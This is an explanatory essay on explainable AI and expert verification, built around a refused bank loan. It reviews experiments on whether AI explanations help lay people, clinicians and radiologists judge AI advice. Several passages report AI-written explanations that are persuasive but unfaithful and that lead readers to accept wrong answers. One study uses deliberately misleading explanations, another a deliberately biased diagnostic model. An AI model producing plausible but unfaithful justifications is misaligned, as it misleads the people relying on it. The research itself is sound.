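# Explaining AI decisions to the public, checking them by experts, and the problem of trusting the expert

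## Who needs an AI decision explained, and what counts as checking it?

Hospitals, banks and courts use artificial intelligence to make decisions about people, or to advise the staff who make them. There are two main ways to find out whether such a decision was a good one. One is explanation, which means telling a person why the system produced a particular output. The other is verification, which means having someone competent check that the decision, or the system behind it, meets a stated standard. Explainable AI (XAI) is the research field devoted to explanation. Verification draws on older fields such as auditing, statistics and software testing.

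A woman asks her bank for a loan. The bank runs her income, debts, payment history and several dozen other facts through a model, a program that uses records of past loans to estimate how likely a borrower is to default. Her estimated risk is above the bank's limit, so the bank refuses. When she asks why, the bank writes back with a few reasons and adds that an expert has reviewed the refusal and found it sound. She has no expertise in AI or lending, so she cannot tell whether these are the real reasons, and she has never heard of the expert.

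In October 2026, the trade news site PYMNTS reported in *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* that banks already let AI score borrowers and draft loan memos, often without updating their own rules.

### Why a trained model is hard to read

*Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a review for the US defence research agency DARPA, describes four obstacles to explaining an algorithm that the computer scientist Ed Felten identified. The algorithm may be confidential. It may be too complex for a lay person to follow. It may use defensible information and still produce unreasonable or discriminatory results. And people may understand how it works but still want to know how that is consistent with the law or morality. Opening the bank's files to the applicant would remove only the first obstacle.

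Complexity is the one that makes trained models special. A traditional credit model is a weighted sum:

score = (weight 1 × income) + (weight 2 × years at current address) + …

Anyone who has the weights can see how much an extra 1,000 of income changes the score, and the change is the same for every applicant. Mueller and colleagues point out that managers can follow a model this simple and defend it to the executives who must sign it off. A neural network computes hundreds of such sums side by side, transforms each result (for instance by turning every negative value into zero), and passes the results to another layer of sums. A small network with 50 inputs and two layers of 200 units contains 50,601 adjustable numbers, and large language models contain billions. The training procedure, not an engineer, set these numbers by repeatedly nudging all of them in whatever direction reduced the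 error on past loans.

So the bank's engineers can print every number and still have no answer for the applicant. No single number represents "income" or "reliability". The effect of an extra 1,000 of income depends on everything else in the file and can even reverse from one applicant to the next. Any explanation short enough for a person to read has to simplify, and Rozario and Čevora (2023) argue in *Explainable AI does not provide the explanations end-users are asking for* that simplifying reduces accuracy.

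The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s did not have this problem because they ran on rules that people had written by hand. MYCIN, a research program for diagnosing blood infections, could explain a diagnosis by listing the rules that had contributed to it. In the 1990s, researchers tried to extract comparable rules from trained neural networks. Demand for explanations grew in the 2010s, as deep networks (those with many layers) spread and the public began to worry about bias in sentencing and credit. DARPA's explainable AI programme, for which Mueller and colleagues wrote their review, specifically targeted deep networks and machine learning.

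### Who is asking

Interpretability, the degree to which people can understand how a model works, varies with the person. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) starts from this idea and sorts the people involved with a model by role. One of its example scenarios is a loan application.

The developers who built the bank's model want to repair it. If it turns down too many people who have recently moved house, they need to find out which inputs and training data are responsible. They are AI experts, who know how models are built, tested and interpreted but may know little about lending. The credit officer is a domain expert, who knows lending but may not know how the model works. The officer has to decide whether to accept the model's score for an applicant or override it. A user, meaning whoever enters the question and gets the output, wants advice to act on. This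 could be a clerk at the counter or a customer who asks the bank's chatbot which loan to apply for.

Auditors want to establish compliance, often long after the decision. Tomsett and colleagues point out that a bank must therefore either store each explanation with the decision or be able to regenerate the exact explanation it gave, which is expensive if it has retrained the model since. Auditors also want formal documentation, which *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) notes can conflict with the simplicity that end users want and the efficiency that developers want.

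Finally, the person affected by the decision may never use the system. A loan applicant who is refused wants to contest the decision or learn what she would have to change. Her interests conflict with the lender's because, as Tomsett and colleagues observe, a lender may fear that applicants who understand the model too well will game it. Some lawmakers have sided with applicants. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that from 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado must show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan and give them a way to correct mistakes. This right to inspect the inputs is much easier to grant than an explanation of what the model did with them.

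In practice, explanations have served the people affected by AI decisions least. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, a 2019 interview study of organisations that use explainability methods, found that engineers and data scientists were by far the main users of explanations of individual outputs, which they used to audit models before release. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) describes a gap between the creators of explanations and their consumers, which arises because developers tend to design for people like themselves. An explanation given to an applicant is therefore quite likely to come from a tool that engineers made for other engineers.

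### The main kinds of explanation

Feature attribution gives each input a share of the responsibility for the output. US lenders have a version simple enough to do by hand. Under the official commentary on refusal notices, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* (the CFPB is the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau), a lender that uses a scoring system must disclose the principal reasons for a refusal, and these must be factors that the system actually scored. One accepted method is to find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just passed. Another compares the applicant with the average of all applicants. Suppose the bank used a scorecard with three factors:

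| Factor | The applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 18 | 30 | 26 |
| Length of residence | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Payment history | 35 | 38 | 40 |

The applicant's largest shortfall is income (12 points) when she is compared with those who narrowly passed, but length of residence (10 points) when she is compared with all applicants. A bank that put only the top factor in its letter could truthfully name either one for the same refusal. An attribution always depends on what the case is compared with, which the applicant will rarely learn.

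Nobody can read directly from a neural network how much each input contributed to a decision, so engineers estimate it with a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the output without changing the model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes several families of these methods. Some delete or mask an input and measure how much the output changes. LIME fits a simple model that imitates the complicated one for inputs close to a single case. Shapley methods, which come from game theory, measure how much adding an input changes the output, averaged over combinations of the other inputs.

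A heat map is a visual attribution, which colours the parts of an image or text that most influenced the decision. Rozario and Čevora reproduce one for a chest X-ray classifier, with a bright patch on the lung where the network found signs of pneumonia. They remark that the patch shows which area the network relied on, but not how it reached the diagnosis from there.

The bank could also show the applicant a few past borrowers whose files resembled hers and how their loans turned out, though this risks exposing other customers' data. Or it could offer a counterfactual, a statement of what would have changed the result, such as "with 3,000 more income we would have accepted you". This is short and tells her what to aim for, but it leaves out most of what the model computed.

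If the bank uses a language model, the model also generates written reasoning, either as steps before the answer (known as chain of thought) or as a justification alongside it. Finally, researchers can analyze the model's internals by looking for patterns of activity inside the network that correspond to concepts, then altering them to see whether the output changes. Only AI experts can do this work, and for now only they can understand most of the results.

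### Explaining and checking

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the model did, and plausible if it seems right to its reader. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, criticized researchers for conflating the two. They gave the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. In that situation, they wrote, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. They also argued that people cannot judge faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. That claim is strong, since experts have tests that do not depend on how convincing an explanation looks, but it is hard to dispute for the applicant reading her letter.

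Sun lists utility as a separate quality, meaning whether an explanation helps people do what they set out to do. An explanation can be useful without being faithful to the model, as Jacovi and Goldberg show with an invented system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because highlighted punctuation would warn them off wrong answers, even though every highlight would misdescribe the model. Written reasoning carries this risk too, since *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that the way developers train language models favours explanations that sound right over accurate ones.

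Even a perfectly faithful explanation does not show whether the decision was a good one. Under the CFPB commentary, a lender must disclose its actual reason, such as "age of automobile", even if the applicant cannot see what the age of a car has to do with repaying a loan. The lender does not have to describe how or why the factor counted against her, so it can write "length of residence" without adding "too short".

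Verification likewise doesn't require explanation. Rozario and Čevora, who write for a consultancy, compare AI systems to medicines. Regulators approve drugs on the strength of randomised trials, patients with no medical knowledge take them, and many accepted drugs work in ways nobody understands. They conclude that rigorous validation serves end users far better than explanation does. That seems right when the question is whether a system works, but the applicant wants to know whether the decision about her was correct. A trial shows that a drug helps similar patients on average, and a validated credit model can still be wrong about her, perhaps because somebody mistyped her income. An explanation might reveal that mistake, while a validation report would not.

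It also matters what the expert checked. "The refusal was sound" could mean that the staff entered her data correctly and applied the limit they were supposed to apply, that the model as a whole predicts default well, or that the refusal broke no law. US bank regulators describe the second kind of check in *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Validation in their sense includes checking the model's conceptual soundness, meaning whether its design suits its purpose, and comparing its predictions with what happened. Monitoring continues while the model is in use.

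In lending, outcomes analysis has the least evidence about refusals like hers. The bank sees which of the applicants it accepted repay, but it does not normally find out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.

The guidance also sets no enforceable standards, and the regulators promise not to criticise a bank for departing from it. It excludes generative AI (systems that produce text or images) and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks by themselves). In November the OCC added *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its own examiners. "Super intelligence" here is the US government's new name for AI in general. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) that the framework covers credit decisions and sets no new expectations for banks, and that the OCC prepared it with the help of AI.

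In both routes, whether the applicant trusts the bank, its model and its expert is separate from whether they are trustworthy, meaning that they deserve that trust. The bank can gain trust by writing a better letter without changing the model, and it can lose trust even when the model works well.

### From the model to the public

There are several steps between the model and the applicant. The model produces a score, and an explanation method turns the computation into something readable. An expert studies the result and any available tests, then forms an opinion. An institution, here the bank, decides what to ask the expert and what to publish. The public, here a single applicant, decides whether to believe what is published.

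Each link can fail while the others hold. The model may have learned a pattern from old loans that no longer predicts anything, even if the explanation method is faithful, the expert honest and the bank candid. If the model is sound, the method may still identify income as the main factor when length of residence mattered more. The expert may misread a correct attribution, or may have tested last year's version of the model. The bank may leave the expert's reservations out of the letter. Even if none of this happens, the applicant may not believe the explanation because of bad experiences with banks.

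If each of the five links held 90% of the time and failures were independent, all five would hold about 59% of the time. Failures are unlikely to be independent, though, because the same bank buys the model, picks the explanation method and pays the expert. One bad incentive can therefore weaken several links at once. Hiring a second expert to vouch for the first adds another link, and the applicant can ask the same questions about the second expert. This problem is known as the regress of trust.

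## Do explanations help people without expertise judge an AI's answer?

If explanations work for people like the loan applicant, the reasons in the bank's letter should help her tell a sound refusal from a mistaken one. Researchers test this by having people answer questions with help from an AI that is sometimes wrong, and showing explanations to only some of them. Lay people, who have no expertise in AI or the subject, mostly became more willing to follow the AI when they saw explanations, whether or not it was right. The clearest exceptions came when participants could check what the explanation said.

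### Following good advice and rejecting bad advice

Asking participants how much they trust an AI is easy but not very informative, because extra trust helps only when the AI is right. A better test measures how often people follow correct advice and how often they reject wrong advice. Researchers use "appropriate reliance" to mean doing both well and "overreliance" to mean following wrong advice.

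Overall accuracy can mislead too. Suppose every question has two possible answers, and people accept 70% of the AI's correct answers and 50% of its wrong ones. Now an explanation makes them accept 10 percentage points more of both. They are no better at telling good advice from bad, but their accuracy may still change:

| Share of the AI's answers that are correct | People's accuracy before | People's accuracy after |
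|---|---|---|
| 80% | 66% | 72% |
| 50% | 60% | 60% |
| 40% | 58% | 56% |

If the AI is right on a share p of the questions, and the explanation makes people accept right and wrong answers more often by the same amount d, the accuracy of their judgments changes by d × (2p − 1). An explanation that only persuades will therefore look useful in any experiment where the AI is right on more than half the questions.

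In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations may have made participants more likely to accept advice whether or not it was correct. Participants followed correct advice 69.9% of the time without explanations and 74.6% with them. They overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. Performance improved overall, but the paper warns against concluding that explanations helped anyone tell good advice from bad, because the effect of explanations on acceptance did not differ reliably between correct and wrong advice.

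More trust does not guarantee better decisions either. Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, asked 1,511 people to predict whether couples who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date. Participants made a first prediction alone and revised it after seeing the AI's. The researchers measured trust by how far people moved:

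weight of advice = (final prediction − first prediction) ÷ (AI's prediction − first prediction)

A score of 0 means someone ignored the AI, and 1 means they adopted its prediction. Some participants saw which factors influenced the model's predictions, either in general or for that couple. Some learned after each prediction what the couple had decided. Explanations did not reliably raise trust. Learning the outcomes did, but improved predictions only slightly, partly because some people overshot the AI's advice and others deliberately went against it.

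### The skin diagnosis experiments

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments that tested lay people and doctors separately on diagnosing skin conditions. *Nature Medicine* published the work in August 2026 under a different title.

In the first, 623 people without medical training looked at photographs of moles and decided whether each was melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless nevus. Everyone saw 12 images, and the AI was right on ten of them. The researchers assigned each participant to one of four groups. One group saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence. The other three groups also saw either a heat map, a set of similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, a language model that can process images.

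The researchers also varied when participants saw the AI's suggestion. Half judged each image alone and then again with the AI's help, while the other half saw the suggestion first and then reconsidered with it hidden.

On average the AI helped, raising lay accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. The written explanations brought the largest gain, 7.7 percentage points, against 4.8 for the bare prediction. Splitting the results by whether the AI was right makes this look much less encouraging:

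| Kind of assistance | Change in lay accuracy when the AI was right (points) | Change when the AI was wrong (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

These figures are from the preprint. According to DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), the journal version has the same figures for the written explanations and the same 14.6-point loss for the prediction alone.

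The four kinds of assistance rank in the same order in both columns, so the kind that helped most when the AI was right also hurt most when it was wrong. We would expect this if the explanations persuaded people without informing them. The written explanations did better on average only because the AI was right on ten of the twelve images. If the effects stayed the same size, lay people would do worse with written explanations than with the bare prediction once the AI's accuracy fell below about 58%. In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, makes a similar point about AI assistance in general. She says that wrong advice hurt more than right advice helped, and that the average rose because the team had managed to train very good models.

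When the AI was wrong, the difference between written explanations and predictions alone was statistically significant, though not by a wide margin (p = 0.035). Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the four kinds of assistance.

Poor explanations persuaded people too. Three dermatologists rated every explanation for correctness and informativeness. When the AI was right, lay participants did better with low-quality written explanations than with low-quality heat maps or similar images, apparently because they followed the text anyway. GPT-4V rarely invented symptoms, but more often cited real warning signs that the photograph showed only partly or unclearly. In one case the AI mistook a harmless but irregular mole for melanoma, and the explanation cited the mole's asymmetry. Asymmetry is a real sign of melanoma, so a reader who looked it up would have felt reassured about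 the wrong answer.

### What the doctors' results can bear

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had a much harder task. They saw photographs of many different skin conditions and typed in their three most likely diagnoses. Working alone, they put the correct diagnosis first only 11.5% of the time. The AI's help raised this by 21.5 percentage points, and its wrong advice barely changed their accuracy.

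The two groups did different tasks, and the doctors started with an accuracy of only 11.5%, so they could not have fallen by 21 points however bad the advice was. These results therefore don't prove that expertise protects people from bad explanations.

A fairer comparison uses the 320 medical students to whom Xu and colleagues gave the doctors' task. The students were more deferential than the doctors, by a modest but statistically significant margin. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead author's department, treats this as evidence that resilience grows with clinical experience. That may be so, but the measure of deference is crude. Xu and colleagues counted people as deferential if they were correct only on cases where the AI was correct, which includes anyone who would have missed the other cases without help. The same problem affects their finding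 that deferential lay people had been less accurate from the start (65.8% against 72.5%), because weak performers are more likely to meet the definition even if they ignore the AI.

DHInsights reports the journal's figures for doctors as a gain of 17.7 points with written explanations and 25.8 with the prediction alone. This difference was not statistically significant, so the experiment does not show that explanations made doctors worse. It does suggest one benefit, since doctors who read the written explanations were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, while doctors working alone showed little such difference.

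Seeing the AI first seemed to make people more deferential. Among lay people, the fully deferential share rose by an average of 8.4 points, but this was not significant once the researchers controlled for other differences. Among doctors, the largest rise was 19 points, with written explanations, which is about four people because the study split 153 doctors across eight conditions. The order made no difference to overall accuracy in the final round.

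The experiments also differed from real medicine in that nobody could examine the patient or ask about their history. Each lay participant saw only two wrong predictions. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions to GPT-4V may have encouraged a confident tone, and newer models may write quite different explanations. Still, Khanna, Wang and colleagues found the same pattern on a smaller scale in 257 medical students in *AI Transparency Paradox*. With explanations, the students' accuracy rose by 4.3 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.6 when it was wrong.

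### Shape puzzles and verbal logic

Explanations sometimes help people reject wrong answers. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on university students, two with visual puzzles and one with verbal logic.

The puzzles show a grid of shapes with one panel missing, and the solver has to work out the rule and pick the missing panel. In the first experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle three times: alone, after seeing the AI's answer, and after seeing an explanation of that answer. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8% but not their confidence, which went from 3.66 to 3.61 on a five-point scale. The explanation then raised their confidence to 3.81 without improving their accuracy, which was 48.8%.

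The second experiment compared separate groups of 20 students on ten hard puzzles, with an AI that was right on six. Students without help solved 24.6%. Groups with the AI solved between 53.5% and 60.5%, and adding a written explanation, a heat map or the model's estimated probability for each option made no significant difference. When the AI was wrong, students with written explanations found the right answer only 16.2% of the time, the lowest rate of any group, compared with 37.5% for those who saw probabilities. That gap was just short of statistical significance.

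For the third experiment, Cohen and colleagues used logic questions from the LSAT, the admissions test for American law schools. The AI was again right on six out of ten questions.

| What students saw with the AI's answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
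| Explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by the AI | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Persuasion alone cannot explain the results in the last row. If the explanations had only made people agree with the AI more, the middle figure would have fallen, but it rose by 20 points. Students who read the AI's explanations were also the only group to do better than the AI itself, but they still failed to correct more than half of its mistakes.

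Cohen and colleagues suggest that the explanations worked here and not on the puzzles because an argument in words suits a question in words, whereas a student has to translate a description of a visual pattern back into shapes. That is plausible, but the experiments cannot establish it. The puzzle explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the logic explanations from ChatGPT-5, a newer model, so the logic explanations may simply have been better. The groups were also small, and all the participants were students in science and technical subjects, who are probably better than most people at following an argument.

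### Arguments on both sides

If one-sided explanations persuade too well, an obvious remedy is to give the other side too. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati tested this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), using problems from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow an explanation but mostly could not solve the problems. Each judged eight AI answers, four of them correct, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

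There were five groups of 25. The first saw only the answer. The second also saw the model's full chain of thought, and the third saw a summary of it. The fourth saw an argument, written afterwards by another model, that the answer was correct. The fifth saw arguments for and against the answer.

| What participants saw with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference (points) |
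|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Argument in favour | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Summary of reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative", and that only two-sided arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures support the second claim less well than the first. People accepted the fewest wrong answers when shown two-sided arguments, but the full trace helped them tell right from wrong just as well, because it raised acceptance of correct answers without changing acceptance of wrong ones. Even the one-sided argument, which came closest to pure persuasion, widened the gap between acceptance of right and wrong answers.

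Each group also made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the drop from 54.2% to 46.9% amounts to about seven judgements, which chance alone could easily produce. The main text reports no significance tests. Showing both sides is promising but needs a larger trial, particularly because it is easy to add.

### Deliberately misleading explanations

In the studies so far, explanations of wrong answers misled people by accident. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) studied what happens when someone misleads people on purpose, for instance by tampering with the software that writes the explanations in a financial adviser's system. They showed 205 people 40 questions each, on subjects from medicine to law, with an AI's answer and an explanation for every question. Ten of the answers were correct and 30 were wrong, and a language model had written a convincing case for each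 wrong one.

Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and gave the main reason for their rating. The explanation was the main reason in about 65% of cases, and in those cases average trust was nearly the same for correct answers (4.59) as for wrong ones (4.53). When people relied on their own knowledge, average trust was 5.76 for correct answers and 4.47 for wrong ones.

The misleading explanations worked best when they resembled the way experts communicate, and less well when they flattered the reader or appealed to emotion. They were also less effective on easy questions. A reader who has learned to distrust flattery and emotional appeals would therefore miss the most effective ones.

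This experiment measured the trust people reported, and the researchers did not test whether anyone would have acted on the wrong answers. They had also filtered out the least convincing explanations beforehand, and the average rating of 4.5 out of 7 indicates only moderate trust. The result does show that people who judged by the explanation had almost no ability to detect a wrong answer.

### Why explanations persuade

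Part of the answer is fluency, or how easily a text reads. Interpreting a heat map or comparing similar images takes some work. Xu and colleagues suggest that a written explanation spares the reader this effort because it connects the features of the image to the diagnosis in one complete story. The explanation can also change what the reader sees. Someone who reads that a mole has an irregular border will probably look and find it irregular. Zewe reports that lay participants found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic, perhaps because vague statements are harder to contradict.

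Text that looks like reasoning may also lead readers to think of the system as a mind at work. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence" encourage this. They add that readers must also believe the system knows better before they will defer to it, since everyone knows people they would not ask to calculate a drug dose. They did not test this conceptual argument on readers.

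Explanations can also give people a false sense that they understand. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to think they understand how things work in much more detail than they do. They asked participants to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then to write step by step how each one worked. Participants then lowered their ratings.

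Palod and colleagues found something similar with AI, although they did not set out to study the illusion. They asked participants whether each explanation had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. For the one-sided argument, 83.0% of responses were positive, the highest share for any type of explanation. Yet a different model had written that argument from the question and answer alone, so it contained no information about how the first model had worked. For the full reasoning traces, which the first model had generated before answering, 56.5% of responses were positive.

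Participants also judged answers less accurately when they found the reasoning trace helpful. In those cases, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly, whereas they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly when they found the trace unhelpful.

The last mechanism is that clinicians and lay people use explanations differently. Orson Xu, the dermatology study's lead author, told Zewe that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, and so catches bad explanations. A lay person uses the explanation to form a first opinion. They have nothing to compare it with, so they rely on it for both the claim and the evidence.

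This account fits several results, including Fan and colleagues' finding about prior knowledge. It also fits the puzzle experiments, where the students who were least confident in their own answer switched to the AI's 81.8% of the time and the most confident switched 35.9% of the time. But people can be confident without knowing much, and a stubborn person will also reject good advice. Zewe reports that making users commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's might help. That would give them something to test, but a lay person's diagnosis may be little better than a guess.

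All these mechanisms assume that people read the explanation, but they often barely do. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) reports that many participants in an online study spent surprisingly little time on it. People sometimes avoid explanations deliberately. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants acting as loan officers used an AI's risk predictions to decide on real $10,000 loans. Some explanations revealed that the AI penalised women or non-white borrowers, and participants who saw this were more likely to overrule the AI. But when participants' bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. In a second experiment, participants undervalued explanations even when these gave them new information and made their decisions more accurate.

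### When the reader can check

Explanations helped most in experiments where people could check them against the material in front of them. An LSAT question, for example, contains everything needed to answer it, so a student can compare each step of the AI's argument with the text. Anyone who reads carefully can then spot a false step, which may even point towards the right answer. People without medical training can't check an explanation about a mole in this way. If the AI cites an irregular border, they don't know how irregular the border of a harmless mole can be.

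Access to evidence can partly make up for people's lack of expertise. Sun reports an experiment in which people judged an AI's verdicts and could easily consult the underlying documents. Explanations did not increase overreliance on the AI, and participants often used the documents to spot explanations that were persuasive but misleading. Those who said they relied heavily on the AI tended to use the explanations more, while those who relied on it less used the evidence.

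Experts can also judge an AI's answer using evidence they already know. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, for instance, explanations improved dermatologists' accuracy by 2.8 points compared with seeing the AI's prediction alone.

Checking also has to be easy enough that people will do it. Like the logic questions, the visual puzzles contained everything needed to check an explanation, but explanations still didn't help. Outside the laboratory, most people don't try to check. Lack and colleagues cite a finding that fewer than 1% of people who see one of Google's AI-written search summaries click through to check it against the source.

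The loan applicant can check only some explanations. If the bank's letter gives the income figure that the model used, she can quickly compare it with her payslips and catch a typing error. If the letter gives only "insufficient income" as the reason, she would need to know how the model weighed income against everything else in her file, and how borrowers like her have repaid in the past, to check that reason.

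## Are experts better judges of AI decisions?

The loan applicant can't judge a reason such as "insufficient income", but a credit officer who has read thousands of loan files might be able to. Expert review and some regulation depend on experts being able to judge such reasons. The US Food and Drug Administration, which oversees medical software, has called on developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

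Few people are both domain experts and AI experts, so researchers have mostly tested the two groups separately. Experienced domain experts usually resisted wrong AI advice better than beginners did, but they still accepted a lot of it, and explanations seldom helped them reject it.

### Clinicians with bad advice

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested the regulators' assumption directly. They gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants cases of acute respiratory failure, with symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays, and asked them to judge whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Participants assessed two cases alone and six with an AI's predictions, and about half the participants also saw heat maps. In three of the six, the predictions came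 from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to predict pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over.

Clinicians working alone were 73.0% accurate. The AI changed this as follows:

| Source of the advice | Prediction only (points) | Prediction and heat map (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps revealed the bias. In one example, they highlighted the patient's bones instead of the lungs because the model was responding to low bone density, a sign of age. Anyone who understood this had good reason to ignore the prediction, yet some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it. The heat maps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost, which could easily be chance. The true benefit could be as large as 7 points, which would still not make up the full loss.

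These clinicians were mostly young (median age 34) and treated hospital patients in general. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes a study of specialists, by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem credible. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

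| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the AI's suggestions were correct, so a test that used only correct suggestions would have shown little benefit from experience. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the beginners, but they still misread more than half of those mammograms. These figures don't predict error rates in practice, because a hospital would probably not keep a product that was wrong 30% of the time.

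Newer trials have found similar results. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate. The AI made them more accurate overall. But it also led them to replace a correct estimate with a wrong one at a rate of about 7%, within the 6% to 11% range found by earlier studies in other medical fields. This rate counts only reversals of a correct first answer, so it isn't comparable with the radiologists' much higher error rates. In their final estimates, the experts gave the AI's estimate nearly as much weight as their own first one.

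Training seems to help doctors avoid being misled by AI. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a simulation with 20 trainee radiologists, the odds of being misled were less than a tenth as high for those with more training. The effect is very large, but the sample was tiny, and the doctors read descriptions of scans rather than the scans themselves. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (2025) also concludes that young pathologists are the most vulnerable to over-reliance.

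The explanations themselves have added little. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. In one of the better studies, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone and 87.7% with an AI's predictions. Adding heat maps raised their accuracy to 88.5%, but that further increase was not statistically significant. In another, 45 emergency physicians used an accurate model with heat maps on real patients, and it didn't change their diagnoses. If they ignored the model, they were safe from its mistakes but weren't checking its decisions either.

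Explanations can still help experts in some settings. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 57 studies, describes one in which clinicians saw both correct and incorrect recommendations and did better overall with explanations. But as the experiments on lay people showed, explanations can raise an overall score just by persuading people to follow the advice, if most of it is correct. The same review counts 11 studies in which clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence, although three of these also reported problems such as overreliance. None of the newer work overturns what Jabbour and colleagues found about biased advice.

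### When an explanation matches what the doctor knows

A doctor who looks at a heat map can judge whether the highlighted area is medically relevant, which a lay person can't. Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, studied how doctors use this ability. They asked 22 doctors and 22 computer science students to imagine choosing which image-recognition models to recommend to an organisation. For each image, participants saw the area the model had supposedly relied on and a score from 0 to 1 for how faithfully this explanation described the model.

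The researchers had made up both the highlighted area and the score. The area was either relevant or plainly irrelevant, and the score was either very high (such as 0.95) or very low (such as 0.05). Participants rated each model from −2 (reject) to +2 (recommend). In the medical task, the models distinguished pneumonia from a collapsed lung on chest X-rays.

| What changed in the explanation | Change in doctors' trust | Change in students' trust |
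|---|---|---|
| Relevant instead of irrelevant area, high score | +1.81 | +0.23 |
| Relevant instead of irrelevant area, low score | +1.11 | 0 |
| High instead of low score, relevant area | +0.82 | +0.32 |
| High instead of low score, irrelevant area | +0.11 | +0.09 |

Han and colleagues conclude that domain experts trust explanations that agree with their knowledge, while lay people trust faithful ones. The evidence for the claim about experts is strong, but the doctors were sometimes right to judge by relevance. If the score is high and the highlighted area is irrelevant, the model really is relying on the wrong area, and a doctor should reject it. But the doctors were wrong to let a relevant area raise their trust by more than a point in the second row, because with a score of 0.05 the highlighted area reveals almost nothing about the model. One doctor wrote that the heat maps mattered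 more than any of the scores.

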